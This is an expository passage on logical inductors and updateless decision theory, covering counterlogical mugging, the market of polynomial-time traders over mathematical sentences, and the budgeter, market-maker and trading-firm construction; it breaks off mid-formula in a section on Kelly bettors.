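# Logical inductors as priors for decision theory, and the difficulty of trading logical sentences

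## Uncertainty about mathematics and the updateless agent

A logical inductor is a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, including ones that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and revises those probabilities day by day as new proofs arrive. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defined the term and gave an algorithm that meets the definition. The algorithm runs a market in which simple trading programs buy and sell shares in sentences, and the prices serve as the probabilities.

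Wei Dai first described updateless decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the web forum LessWrong, where much of the later discussion also took place. Most decision theories have an agent pick the act that is best given everything it now knows. An updateless agent instead picks the general rule of conduct that is best according to its earlier beliefs, and keeps to that rule even when later information suggests that breaking it would be better. Some of what the agent later learns is mathematics, so its earlier beliefs have to cover mathematics too. Logical inductors are the best-developed source of such beliefs. But an inductor keeps revising its probabilities, and an agent that acts on the newest ones abandons commitments that its earlier self would have made.

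### Logical uncertainty

Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty with the example of a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. Someone who knows the program may be unsure of the output because the input depended on a coin toss she did not see. She can resolve this uncertainty only by finding out how the coin landed. But she may also know the input and not have worked out what the program does with it, for example if it computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even. In that case she needs more time to think, not a new observation. This second kind is logical uncertainty, which is about statements whose truth already follows from what one accepts.

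A classical probability distribution has no room for it. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and suppose that φ is true. Then φ follows from the axioms of arithmetic alone, so any statement at all implies it, "1 + 1 = 2" included. Hence

Pr(φ) ≥ Pr(1 + 1 = 2) = 1.

If φ is false, the same argument applied to its negation gives Pr(φ) = 0. So every theorem gets probability 1 and every refutable sentence gets 0, whether or not anyone has found the proof. A reasoner whose beliefs obey the laws of probability would have to know every theorem in advance, which philosophers call logical omniscience.

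This problem also affects ordinary empirical reasoning. To weigh evidence for a hypothesis, one must know how probable the hypothesis makes that evidence. As the Alignment Forum's *Logical Uncertainty* points out, this requires knowing what the hypothesis implies. A physicist who cannot yet solve her equations does not know what her hypothesis implies.

Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950. In 1967, Leonard Savage wanted an extension of probability theory that accounts for the effort of thinking. That same year, Ian Hacking discussed weaker laws for limited reasoners. Under one proposal of this kind, a reasoner must consider A no more probable than B only once she has proved that A implies B. This removes the absurdity but doesn't say what probability φ should have in the meantime. About 10 per cent seems sensible for someone who can't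 compute the digit quickly, and one would like a theory that implies this.

The standard defence of the probability laws, which appeals to Dutch books, does not help here. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person considers fair but that together are certain to lose her money. As Ellery Eells observed in 1990, a bookmaker can build one against anyone who does not know a logical fact that he knows. Suppose a person will buy or sell, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if a certain digit of pi is odd. A bookmaker who has computed the digit can take the winning side and gain 50 cents without risk. Her price is therefore irrational by the Dutch book standard, although she had no better one available. Logical induction relaxes the standard by counting only opponents with limited computing power.

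Digits of pi are a clean example of uncertainty about mathematics, but agents need to handle it in other settings too. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey written for mathematicians, considers a program that can read another program's source code and has to decide whether to cooperate with it. The other program's code determines what it will do, but until the first program has proved what that is, it needs some degree of confidence to act on.

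### Choosing a policy before the facts are in

An agent's prior is its set of beliefs before it receives a given piece of information. The textbook way to update on that information is conditioning, in which the agent eliminates every possibility the information excludes and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add to 1. It then picks the act with the highest expected value. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does for every input it might receive. In everyday cases, the agent ends up doing the same thing whether it conditions and then picks an act, or picks the best policy by its prior and then follows it. The two procedures can lead to different acts when the agent's reward in one case depends on what it would have done in another.

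The standard example comes from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an imaginary being who is perfectly honest and can predict what anyone would do, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The calculation below uses $10 and $100 instead.

| Policy | Tails | Heads | Value before the toss |
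|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$10 | +$100 | 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The agent learns of the game only after the coin has landed tails. If it now conditions on tails, it ignores the $100 it could have won on heads and chooses between losing $10 and losing nothing. LessWrong's *Counterfactual mugging* accordingly lists refusal as the answer under both of the main academic theories: causal decision theory, which counts only what an act causes, and evidential decision theory, which counts whatever the act is evidence for. Yet LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that followers of such theories would see the value of agreeing if asked before the toss. Given warning, they would even bind themselves to pay. Nesov imagines a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits a larger sum if it fails to pay Omega. An agent that would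 like to sign such a contract lacks reflective consistency, the property of never wanting to bind or replace the way one's later self decides.

The updateless agent pays without a contract. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the procedure formally. Before it looks at any input, the agent computes for each possible policy f the expected utility

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

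where the sum runs over the possible courses of events E, U(E) is the value of E to the agent, and M(f, E) is the weight it gives to E on the supposition that it implements f. It finds the policy f* with the highest total, and on receiving input X it does f*(X). Nothing in the procedure revises M in the light of X. The input only selects which line of the chosen policy to carry out. M also contains a good deal of mathematics, because what happens if the agent implements f depends on what other computations, such as a predictor's, then produce.

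Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give a game equivalent to the Omega example that needs only an opponent who understands the player well. Alice draws a card that is high or low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. (Bob's own payoff makes honesty his best course.) If Alice shows a low card, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, and she loses a full dollar whenever she draws one. Showing low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average, while never showing costs 25 cents every time. Never showing is the better policy on average, even though it means losing 25 cents she could have kept when the card is low. People follow the same policy when they refuse to answer an innocent question so that their silence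 on other occasions gives nothing away.

There are two serious objections to paying. The first is that the money that goes to people disposed to pay does not by itself make paying rational. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes this point in *On Functional Decision Theory* about a related puzzle, in which a predictor rewards people who leave a visible $1,000 on the table. He argues that the rational choice is to take the money, even though nearly everyone who leaves it goes home richer. The second objection is that the $45 depends on what else the prior contains. One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* invented "No-mega", who rewards only people who would have refused Omega. Another worked out the consequences for stakes in the ratio of ten to one. If the agent expects to meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying is worth 45(1 − p) and refusing is worth 100p, so paying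 is better only when p is below 9/29, or about 0.31. The usual reply is that an agent whom Omega has actually approached has little reason to suppose that No-mega is also watching, which may be right but is a defense of a particular prior.

Reflective consistency, the main attraction of the theory, is also less secure than its advocates often assume. Participants in the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* knew of no theorem showing that an updateless agent would always choose to remain updateless, and at least one thought the claim was probably false.

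### A digit of pi in place of the coin

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) raised the question of where the 0.5 in Nesov's calculation comes from. If it expresses only the agent's ignorance before the toss, then a coin is not essential. Let Omega announce that, before it knew the parity of the trillionth digit of pi, it resolved to ask for $10 if the digit was even, and to give $100 if the digit was odd and the agent would have paid had it been even. The digit, Omega adds, is even. This is counterlogical mugging: a choice whether to pay because one would have been rewarded had a mathematical fact been otherwise. (People have long since computed that digit. What matters is that the agent had not done so when it formed its prior.)

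If the agent's beliefs give probability q to the digit's being odd, the paying policy is worth

100q − 10(1 − q) = 110q − 10 dollars,

which is positive whenever q exceeds 1/11. At q = 0.5 the policy is worth $45, as before. At q = 0, where the agent ends up once it has done the calculation, it is worth −$10. So everything turns on which beliefs about mathematics the agent uses to choose its policy.

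The best argument for paying concerns delegation. In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), an agent that cannot yet compute the digit writes a program to face Omega in its place. The program will have all the computing power it needs, and the agent keeps the proceeds. All that matters about the program is whether it pays when asked. At the present stakes, writing a program that pays amounts to accepting a bet that wins $100 if the digit is odd and loses $10 if it is even. Any agent that considers odd and even about equally likely will take that bet. If the same agent would refuse to pay after computing the digit itself, it wants the program to decide differently from its own later self, so it is not reflectively consistent.

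The argument against paying is that the agent now has a proof that the digit is even. Unlike a coin, which could have landed the other way, the digit is not odd in any consistent world, so the $10 secures a reward only in an impossible situation. The same post concedes that, to the agent, the request looks like being asked to pay because 2 + 2 = 4. It is also unclear what Omega could be predicting when it asks how the agent would act if arithmetic were different, which raises doubt about whether the whole aim makes sense.

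I think one reply to the post identifies the crux, which is that "what kind of AI should I write?" may have a different answer from "what decision theory should I be following?"

The delegation argument is strong for a designer who does not know the digit, but much weaker for an agent that has already computed it and has no successor to write.

Hardly anyone would pay in every case. If Omega ran the same game on the third digit of pi, which is 4, most people would keep their $10 without feeling that they had let down an earlier self. Yet a person who knows six digits today might well want her future self, who has memorised a hundred, to pay when the game uses the fiftieth. These cases fall on opposite sides of a boundary between the mathematics that an agent may take for granted when it chooses its policy and the mathematics that it must treat as open. Demski and Garrabrant list logical updatelessness,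 the general problem of how to be updateless about mathematical facts as well as observations, among the open problems of decision theory.

An updateless agent can calculate a digit that its prior treats as uncertain, as long as its policy determines what it does with the result. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), a report on a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contrasts the mugging with a plain bet. Suppose the agent is offered a $10 bet at even odds on the digit's parity, with time to calculate. Betting blindly is worth nothing on average, while the policy "calculate, then back the right side" is worth $10, so the prior favours calculating. In the mugging, the policy "calculate, then refuse to pay if the digit is even" is worth $0 by the same prior, because in the odd case Omega foresees the refusal and withholds the $100.

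The workshop participants also tried to construct a "logical prior" for such an agent. Their last attempt starts from several theories of arithmetic, for example one that adds the axiom "the billionth digit of pi is even" and one that adds "the billionth digit of pi is odd". One of these must be inconsistent, but the contradiction only appears after a long calculation, and shorter proofs in either theory look sensible. The agent samples valid proofs at random, with probabilities that depend on their length, and uses them to estimate the utility of running different programs. It then runs the program with the highest estimate. Given a suitable weighting of the theories, this agent pays in the mugging and still calculates the digit when someone offers it the plain bet.

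The construction leaves the weighting open, and the agent's opinions about unproved mathematics would have to come from that weighting. A logical inductor produces such opinions by a definite computation, with a new set every day. It may price the sentence "this remote digit is odd" at about one half on an early day, then near zero after a proof arrives that the digit is even. Whether the agent pays Omega then depends on which day's prices it uses as its prior.

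## How logical sentences are traded

A logical inductor's prices come from an imaginary exchange. Each day, a reasoner posts a price for every sentence of some formal language and has to buy or sell any quantity at those prices. The traders are programs that deal only with the reasoner, so the reasoner loses whatever a trader wins.

### Prices, proofs and shares

A pricing is a computable function that assigns each sentence a rational number from 0 to 1. A market is a computable sequence of pricings P₁, P₂, P₃, …, one for each day, and Pₙ(φ) is the price of the sentence φ on day n. A share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. A reasoner who prices a share of φ at 75 cents therefore treats φ as 75 per cent probable.

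Most people know at once that "1+1 is even" is true, but they have to count when the sum is a long string of ones. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted to separate what a reasoner already believes from what it could work out with more effort. They picture a large spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. Each day, the reasoner has to fill in one column with the prices.

A deductive process supplies the proofs. It is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ and so on, where Dₙ contains everything the process has proven by day n. It works like a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a shared database. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters, so a theorem whose shortest proof is a million characters long arrives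 on day one million. Traders cannot pay to have a sentence settled sooner. The basic statements can also describe the pixels of a webcam image, or a mixture of pixels and arithmetic.

On any given day the process has settled only a few sentences, so the framework uses worlds to value shares in the rest. A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence, and it is consistent with Dₙ if it makes everything in Dₙ true and follows the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not". Such a world cannot make both φ and its negation true, but it can make a false statement of arithmetic true until the deductive process produces something that rules this out. The standard is deliberately weak because a limited reasoner can check a finite list of sentences against the rules for "and", "or" and "not", but has no general way to tell whether a world agrees with everything that the axioms of arithmetic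 imply.

### Writing an order

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate an order with a trader that knows some basic arithmetic and suspects that the market's price for Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is too extreme.

| Sentence | Price | Order | Cash paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1+1=2 | 90 cents | buy 4 shares | $3.60 |
| 1+1≠2 | 5 cents | sell 3 shares | −$0.15 |
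| Goldbach's conjecture | 98 cents | sell 1 share | −$0.98 |
| Total | | | $2.47 |

A trader can sell shares it does not own. It collects the price now and owes $1 per share if the sentence is true.

The numbers in the "order" column are the output of a formula. What a trader actually hands in each day is a trading strategy, which fixes how much to buy or sell at any prices the market might post. A strategy for day n has the form

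T = ξ₁ · (φ₁ − φ₁\*ⁿ) + … + ξₖ · (φₖ − φₖ\*ⁿ).

Here φᵢ\*ⁿ is the price of φᵢ on day n, so each bracket means "buy one share of φᵢ at today's price". The coefficient ξᵢ is the number of shares, and a negative number means a sale. Each coefficient may depend on all prices up to and including today's, but must do so continuously. The trader must build it from prices and fixed rational numbers by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two quantities, and dividing by quantities that are at least 1. For example, the coefficient max(0, φ\*⁶ − ψ\*⁷) is the amount by which the price of φ on day 6 exceeds the price of ψ on day 7, or zero if it doesn't. If those prices are 50 and 20 cents, the coefficient is 0.3 shares.

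Every order has a net value of zero at that day's prices, because the trader pays the market price for the shares. The trader can profit only later, when prices change or new proofs appear.

A trader can profit by correcting the relation between two prices, without predicting whether either sentence is true. Suppose the market prices φ at 40 cents and its double negation, "not not φ", at 55 cents. One strategy in *Logical Induction* buys a number of shares of the cheaper sentence equal to the price gap in dollars, and sells the same number of the more expensive one. Here it buys 0.15 shares of φ for 6 cents and sells 0.15 shares of "not not φ" for 8.25 cents. The two sentences have the same truth value in every consistent world, so the shares cancel and the trader keeps 2.25 cents whatever φ is about. In older methods of pooling expert forecasts, by contrast, each expert has to predict the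 outcome.

A trader is a sequence of strategies, one for each day. It is efficiently computable if some program writes out the strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

### Plausible net worth and exploitation

To assess a trader on day n, one adds up its orders so far to get its cash and shares, then values the shares in each world consistent with Dₙ. Garrabrant and colleagues call the results the plausible assessments of the trader's net worth. The order in the table above has four cases, because "1+1≠2" is the negation of "1+1=2".

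| 1+1=2 | Goldbach's conjecture | Value of the shares | Net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 4 − 1 = $3 | +$0.53 |
| true | false | $4 | +$1.53 |
| false | true | −3 − 1 = −$4 | −$6.47 |
| false | false | −$3 | −$5.47 |

Once the deductive process proves that 1+1=2, it rules out the last two rows. The trader is then sure of at least 53 cents, although Goldbach's conjecture is still open.

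A trader exploits a market, relative to a deductive process, if the set of values

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, …, and W a world consistent with Dₙ }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, some fixed sum covers the worst plausible assessment on every day, while the best assessments eventually pass any figure one cares to name.

A trader can exploit a market that prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day by buying one share every day. Until the deductive process proves the sentence, there is a consistent world in which 1+1=2 is false, and in that world the trader has lost 50 cents on every share. Once the sentence is proved, each share is worth $1 in every remaining world, so the trader has gained 50 cents on every share. If the proof comes on day 100, the trader's largest possible loss is $49.50, on day 99. Its gain is $50 on day 100 and $5,000 on day 10,000.

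The lower bound rules out traders that profit only by risking ever larger sums. Suppose that the price of some sentence swings between 40 and 60 cents forever. One trader buys 10 shares at the low price and sells them at the high one, then does the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000, and keeps multiplying its purchase by ten. It makes 20 cents a share in every round. But after it pays $400 for 1,000 shares, with only $22 in earlier profits, its worst assessment is −$378, and one round later it is −$3,778. This trader does not exploit the market, since no fixed sum covers its risk. A more cautious trader that never holds more than one share does exploit the market, because it risks only 40 cents and gains 20 cents on every swing. It also never has to wait for a proof, because it makes its money by reselling.

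A trader can also profit from a proof that settles none of the sentences it bought. Shares in undecidable sentences, which the axioms neither prove nor refute, never pay out. Let φ and ψ be two such sentences, and suppose that "φ or ψ" is provable. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the deductive process proves "φ or ψ", at least one of the two is true in every remaining world, so the shares are worth at least $10 and the trader is at least $5 ahead. If the market kept offering these prices, the trader could repeat the purchase and exploit it. The prices of undecidable sentences therefore have to respect the provable logical relations between them.

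### Why orders must be continuous

A trader's order depends on the day's prices. The algorithm that sets those prices searches for ones at which the traders' combined orders could make almost no profit. Such prices might not exist if a small change in price could make an order jump.

Garrabrant and colleagues show this with a sentence χ that amounts to "my price today is below 50 cents". Arithmetic can express such self-reference by standard techniques. If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and its shares are worth $1, so traders gain by buying. If the price is 50 cents or more, χ is false and traders gain by selling. A trader that buys one share at any price below 50 cents and sells one share at any other price therefore has a profitable order at every price, so no price will make it stop trading.

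A continuous order avoids this problem. Suppose the trader buys one share at 49 cents or less, sells one share at 51 cents or more, and changes its order linearly in between. At 49.9 cents it buys a tenth of a share, and at 50 cents it does nothing. Any continuous rule that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must trade nothing at some price between them. Oscar Cunningham, commenting on Yuan's *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016), gives the same account of a trader that bets for a sentence when its price is above 60 per cent and against it when the price is below. With continuous orders, that trader must shift gradually from one side to the other.

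The drawback of this solution is that 50 cents is not a good price for χ in the everyday sense, because at exactly 50 cents χ is false and its shares are worthless. A trader that could tell 50 cents from 49.999 would sell, but a continuous trader cannot react to so small a difference. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the rule as giving traders access to prices at only finite precision, and they argue that something like it is necessary if the market is to have accurate beliefs about itself. The rule limits traders little on other sentences. Their proofs usually start from a trader that acts at a sharp threshold, then replace the threshold with a narrow continuous ramp.

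### The logical induction criterion

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader can exploit it. Such a market is called a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Levine still used essentially the same definition in 2026, requiring that no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk make unbounded profit.

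*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the work, presents the criterion as a weakening of the old rule against Dutch books. Losses count only if an efficient program can inflict them without limit while risking no more than a fixed sum. A bookmaker who knows one digit of pi can therefore still win 50 cents from a logical inductor, but, as Yuan explains, he can make arbitrarily large amounts only by accepting arbitrarily large risks.

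Suppose a market values "1+1=2" at 50 cents for a million days and at $1 ever after. A trader that buys one share a day makes $500,000 in the first million days and nothing afterwards. Its profit is finite, so it does not exploit the market. More generally, a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, because the logical induction criterion constrains the whole infinite sequence of prices and not the prices on any particular day. An agent that wants to use one day's prices as its prior therefore needs some further reason to trust them.

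### Late settlement and undecidable sentences

When a trader buys a share for 40 cents, there is normally some consistent world in which the share is worthless, so the purchase uses up 40 cents of the fixed sum the trader can risk. The trader can't risk that money again until the deductive process settles the sentence or the trader sells the share.

One trader in the proofs of *Logical Induction* looks for underpriced sentences in an infinite list and never holds more than one unsettled share in total. Each day it checks, within a limited number of steps, whether the deductive process has settled its earlier purchases. The check may detect a settlement late, but it never reports one that has not happened.

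A trader like this can be extremely slow. Suppose that every sentence φₙ on the list is a theorem, that the deductive process proves φₙ only on day 10ⁿ, and that the market always prices φₙ at 95 cents on day n. The trader buys φ₁ on day 1, and the purchase settles on day 10. It then buys φ₁₀, which settles on day 10¹⁰, about 27 million years later. Its third purchase settles on a day whose number has ten billion digits, and by then it has made 15 cents. Because its profits grow without limit, the trader would exploit a market that kept underpricing the list, so the criterion rules out such a market. But the argument gives no useful estimate of when the prices will improve. Garrabrant and colleagues chose their traders to make the proofs simple, and they point out that cleverer traders would profit sooner.

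Better traders cannot remove the problem entirely, because no algorithm can compute, for every provable sentence and every margin, a day after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of $1. If one could, we could decide whether any given sentence is provable by running two searches side by side, one for a proof and one for a day when the price is further from $1 than the algorithm's output allows. The first search would succeed if the sentence is provable, and otherwise the second would, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles at some distance below $1. But no algorithm can decide provability for a theory that can describe computer programs.

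Late settlement also makes it hard to tell skill from luck. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, studied this in a simpler setting, without a market, where forecasters predict fair coins. They predict the first coin once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times and so on, and they see how a coin landed only after making all their predictions about it. Each prediction loses points equal to its squared error. The best possible forecaster always answers 50 per cent and loses a quarter of a point each time. A "gambler" always predicts heads with certainty, losing nothing if the coin lands heads and a full point if it lands tails.

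After four coins and 1,111 predictions, the best forecaster has lost about 278 points. The gambler has lost at most 111 points if the fourth coin lands heads, but at least 1,000 if it lands tails. The next coin counts ten times as much as the fourth and can overturn the ranking, so total scores never settle on the better forecaster. Giving less weight to later predictions works for this sequence, but it fails if the blocks of predictions grow faster. The paper's remedy is to compare two forecasters only on predictions that were each made after the previous one's result was known. This stops a gambler from placing a thousand copies of the same bet before anyone learns the outcome.

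The same thing can happen with mathematical sentences. *Logical Induction* gives an example with blocks of 1, 10, 100 and more sentences, where every sentence in a block depends on whether the same very distant digit of pi is even. A trader that buys every sentence in a block at 50 cents is a gambler in the above sense. With 1,000 open shares, it has $500 at stake against earlier winnings of at most $55.50, and the gap grows with each block. Its risk has no limit, so it cannot exploit the market however lucky it is. But a trader that has found a real mistake in the prices must also limit its risk, so it can keep only a few bets open and has to wait for them to settle before making more.

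Shares in an undecidable sentence never pay out, but a trader can still profit from them on paper. Suppose the price of an undecidable sentence φ falls towards zero, and a trader buys one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents, and so on. It never spends more than $1 in total, but the number of shares it holds grows without limit. Because the deductive process never refutes φ, there is always a consistent world in which each share is worth $1. The value of the trader's holdings in such worlds has no upper bound, so the trader exploits the market without ever receiving a payout.

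The definition deliberately counts such a profit, though one might call it fictitious. The effect is reasonable, because the price of a sentence cannot converge to zero when nothing refutes it. But the definition cannot establish which intermediate price is right. If φ trades at 40 cents, traders can check that price against those of related sentences, but no settlement will ever show that 60 cents would have been better.

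### Traders with more computing power

The criterion protects the reasoner only against traders that run in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues chose this class mainly because it is mathematically convenient. With a stricter limit, such as linear time, the same method gives a market that needs less computation but misses more patterns.

Some limit on traders' computing time is unavoidable, though. A computable market is itself a program, so a trader with enough time can run it to find the day's prices before writing its order. Let χₙ be the self-referential sentence "the price of χₙ on day n is below 50 cents". The trader buys one share if it calculates that the price will be below 50 cents, and otherwise sells one. Its order is a fixed number, which satisfies the continuity rule, and it gains at least 50 cents every time. If it keeps only one such bet open at once, it exploits the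 market. So if the deductive process covers arithmetic, every computable market can be exploited by some computable trader. A logical inductor's prices must therefore take more than polynomial time to compute, since otherwise this trader would be efficient.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the inventors of logical induction, argued in the discussion under Yuan's post that the polynomial limit leaves out little of what mathematicians do. He reasoned that if people have some procedure for guessing correctly before they have a proof, a polynomial-time program could presumably trade on those guesses, and the market's prices would have to become at least as accurate. He made a similar claim about analogies between two fields, if someone can efficiently list the pairs of matching statements. Mike Shulman replied that he was not sure many real analogies could be put in that form.

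The limit matters for facts that take a very long time to compute. If no efficient method can predict a sequence of ever more distant digits of pi, a trader with enough computing power could still work out each digit and buy the winning side, and the criterion would not rule out its profits. Omega in the counterlogical mugging is this kind of opponent, since it already knows the digit when it makes its offer.

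## How the market finds its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm for computing a logical inductor sets prices each day using three subroutines. The budgeter limits how much each trader can lose, the trading firm adds the limited orders of many traders into one large order, and the market maker searches for prices at which that order can gain almost nothing. Because each order is a formula, the market maker can calculate what the traders would buy at any given prices before posting them.

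### A toy market

The simplified market below has one sentence φ and two traders, and ignores budgets and weights. At a price of p dollars, trader A orders 2(0.9 − p) shares and trader B orders 0.3 − p, where a negative number is a sale. So A buys at any price below 90 cents, and B buys only below 30. Together they order

2(0.9 − p) + (0.3 − p) = 2.1 − 3p shares,

which is zero at p = 0.70.

| Trader | Order at 70 cents | Result if φ is proven | Result if φ is refuted |
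|---|---|---|---|
| A | buy 0.4 shares for $0.28 | +$0.12 | −$0.28 |
| B | sell 0.4 shares for $0.28 | −$0.12 | +$0.28 |

A and B both trade with the reasoner, but their orders cancel, so in effect A buys from B and the reasoner risks nothing. At other prices the reasoner could lose money. At 60 cents, the two traders together would buy 0.3 shares from the reasoner and gain 12 cents if φ is true. At 80 cents, they would sell it 0.3 shares and gain 24 cents if φ is false.

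Some orders do not fall to zero at any price, such as an order to always buy one share. For that order, the market maker sets the price at $1, where the buyer cannot profit.

### The market maker

When the order covers several sentences, the number of shares it buys in one of them may depend on the prices of all the others, so the market maker has to find all the prices together. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that suitable prices exist with a rule for adjusting a trial list of prices V:

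new price of φ = max(0, min(1, V(φ) + T(V)[φ])).

Here T(V)[φ] is the number of shares of φ that the combined order buys at the trial prices. The rule raises the price of anything the order buys and lowers the price of anything it sells, but keeps every price between 0 and 1. Adding a number of shares to a price is odd, as the paper notes, but the proof only needs prices that the rule leaves unchanged. At those prices, for each sentence φ, the order either doesn't trade φ, buys it at $1, or sells it at $0, so it can't profit in any world.

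Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. According to the theorem, any continuous rule that maps a cube into itself leaves at least one point unchanged. The possible price lists for k sentences form a k-dimensional cube, and the rule is continuous because orders must be continuous.

The theorem does not show how to find the fixed point, and repeating the rule may never reach it. In the toy market, a trial price of 0.6 leads to 0.9, then 0.3, and then alternates between 1 and 0.1 forever. The algorithm instead tries the finite lists of rational prices one by one. On day n, it stops at the first list where that day's order can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. The fixed point may involve irrational prices, but the largest possible gain changes continuously with the prices, so some rational list nearby will always pass.

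This tolerance is 50 cents on day 1 and about a tenth of a cent on day 10. If the toy orders arrived on day 1, the market maker could accept any price from about 42 to 88 cents, and its choice would depend only on the order in which the search lists the rational numbers. On day 10, the price would have to be between about 69.9 and 70.05 cents. Over all days, the gains add up to less than ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = $1.

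The market maker also gives a price of zero to every sentence that is not in the day's order. If no trader has yet traded on some distant digit of pi, then "the digit is odd" and "the digit is even" both have a price of zero. This is awkward for an updateless agent that uses an early day's prices as its prior, since many of those prices may be zeros that reflect no judgement about the sentence.

The market maker does not use the deductive process. It sets prices to limit traders' gains under every assignment of true and false to sentences, including assignments that contradict proven theorems. Proofs affect the prices only through the budgeter and through traders whose programs use them.

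### The budgeter

The budgeter limits each trader's losses to a fixed budget of b dollars, so that one trader's large losses can't offset another's large gains. If the algorithm simply added up the traders' orders, one trader could gain a million dollars while another lost a million, and their combined gain would still be below $1.

Before each order, it goes through the worlds consistent with everything proven so far. For each world W it computes the money the trader has left there, which is b plus the trader's net worth in W, and the amount today's order would lose there. It then multiplies the order by

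the smallest value, over all such W, of 1 / max(1, loss in W ÷ money left in W).

The factor is 1 if the trader can afford the order in every consistent world. Suppose a trader with a budget of $1 and no earlier bets orders 4 shares at 40 cents. It would lose $1.60 if the sentence were false, so the factor is 1/1.6 = 0.625 and the budgeter lets it buy 2.5 shares for $1.

The budgeter also cancels all of a trader's later orders if the trader's original orders, before any scaling, would have brought its net worth to −b or lower in some world that was consistent on an earlier day. The trader in the example can therefore never trade again under its $1 budget, even if a proof the next morning shows that its 2.5 shares gained $1.50.

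The rule does no harm because the firm runs a separate copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget. If a trader's worst assessment is a loss of $37, the rule does not interfere with its copies that have budgets of $38 or more. The algorithm needs all these copies because the amount a trader will put at risk isn't known in advance.

The budgeter can compute its factor because each order involves only finitely many sentences, so the budgeter has to distinguish only finitely many worlds. The method fails if a single order can involve infinitely many sentences.

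### The trading firm

The trading firm needs a list of all efficient traders, but no program can determine in general whether another program runs in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues get around this with a standard trick. They list every pair of a program and a polynomial, and on day n they run the program for at most as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program has produced a valid order by then, the firm uses it, and otherwise that entry makes no trade that day. Every entry is then an efficient trader, and every efficient trader appears at least once.

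Trader k joins on day k. The firm multiplies the orders of its copy with budget b by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, so the total order is

Σₖ Σ_b 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ · (order of trader k under budget b).

There are infinitely many budgets, but on any one day every sufficiently large one leaves the orders unchanged, so the firm can add up their shares in a single step. The weights also limit the firm's losses. If every copy lost its entire budget, the firm would lose Σₖ 2⁻ᵏ · Σ_b b·2⁻ᵇ = 1 × 2 = $2.

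Suppose some efficient trader could exploit the prices. It has some number k on the list, and because its losses are bounded, some budget b is large enough never to restrict its trades. Leaving out its trades before day k changes its net worth by only a fixed sum. The firm holds a fixed fraction of this trader's position, and everything else the firm holds can lose at most $2. If the trader's best assessments grew without limit, the firm's would too. But the market maker chose each day's prices to keep the firm's total gain below $1 in every world. So no efficient trader can exploit the prices, and the algorithm is a logical inductor.

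The same inequalities limit how much any one trader can win. If the copy of trader k with budget b reaches a net worth of X in some consistent world, then

2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ · X − 2 < 1, so X < 3 · 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ.

The limit is $24,576 for trader 10 with a budget of $3, and about $7.6 × 10³⁰ for trader 100 with a budget of $1. How soon a limit affects the prices depends on how the trader bets. A trader that starts with $1 and doubles its money on every settled bet would pass the larger limit on its 103rd bet, so the market must correct the error before then. A trader that gains ten cents per bet would need more than 10³¹ bets to pass it.

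### How influence moves to good predictors

The weights in the firm are fixed, but the amount a trader can bet changes with its gains and losses. A trader that started with $1 and has gained $9 in every consistent world can risk $10 on its next order, while one that has lost its dollar cannot bet at all.

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, derive exact formulas for a simpler market that works in a similar way. Each trader has a fixed forecast and stakes the fraction of its wealth that gives the fastest expected growth, a strategy called Kelly betting. Traders bet on one event at a time and learn the outcome before the next. If wᵢ is trader i's share of all wealth and pᵢ its forecast, the market price is the weighted average Σ wᵢpᵢ. When the event happens, trader i's wealth becomes

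wᵢ · pᵢ / price,

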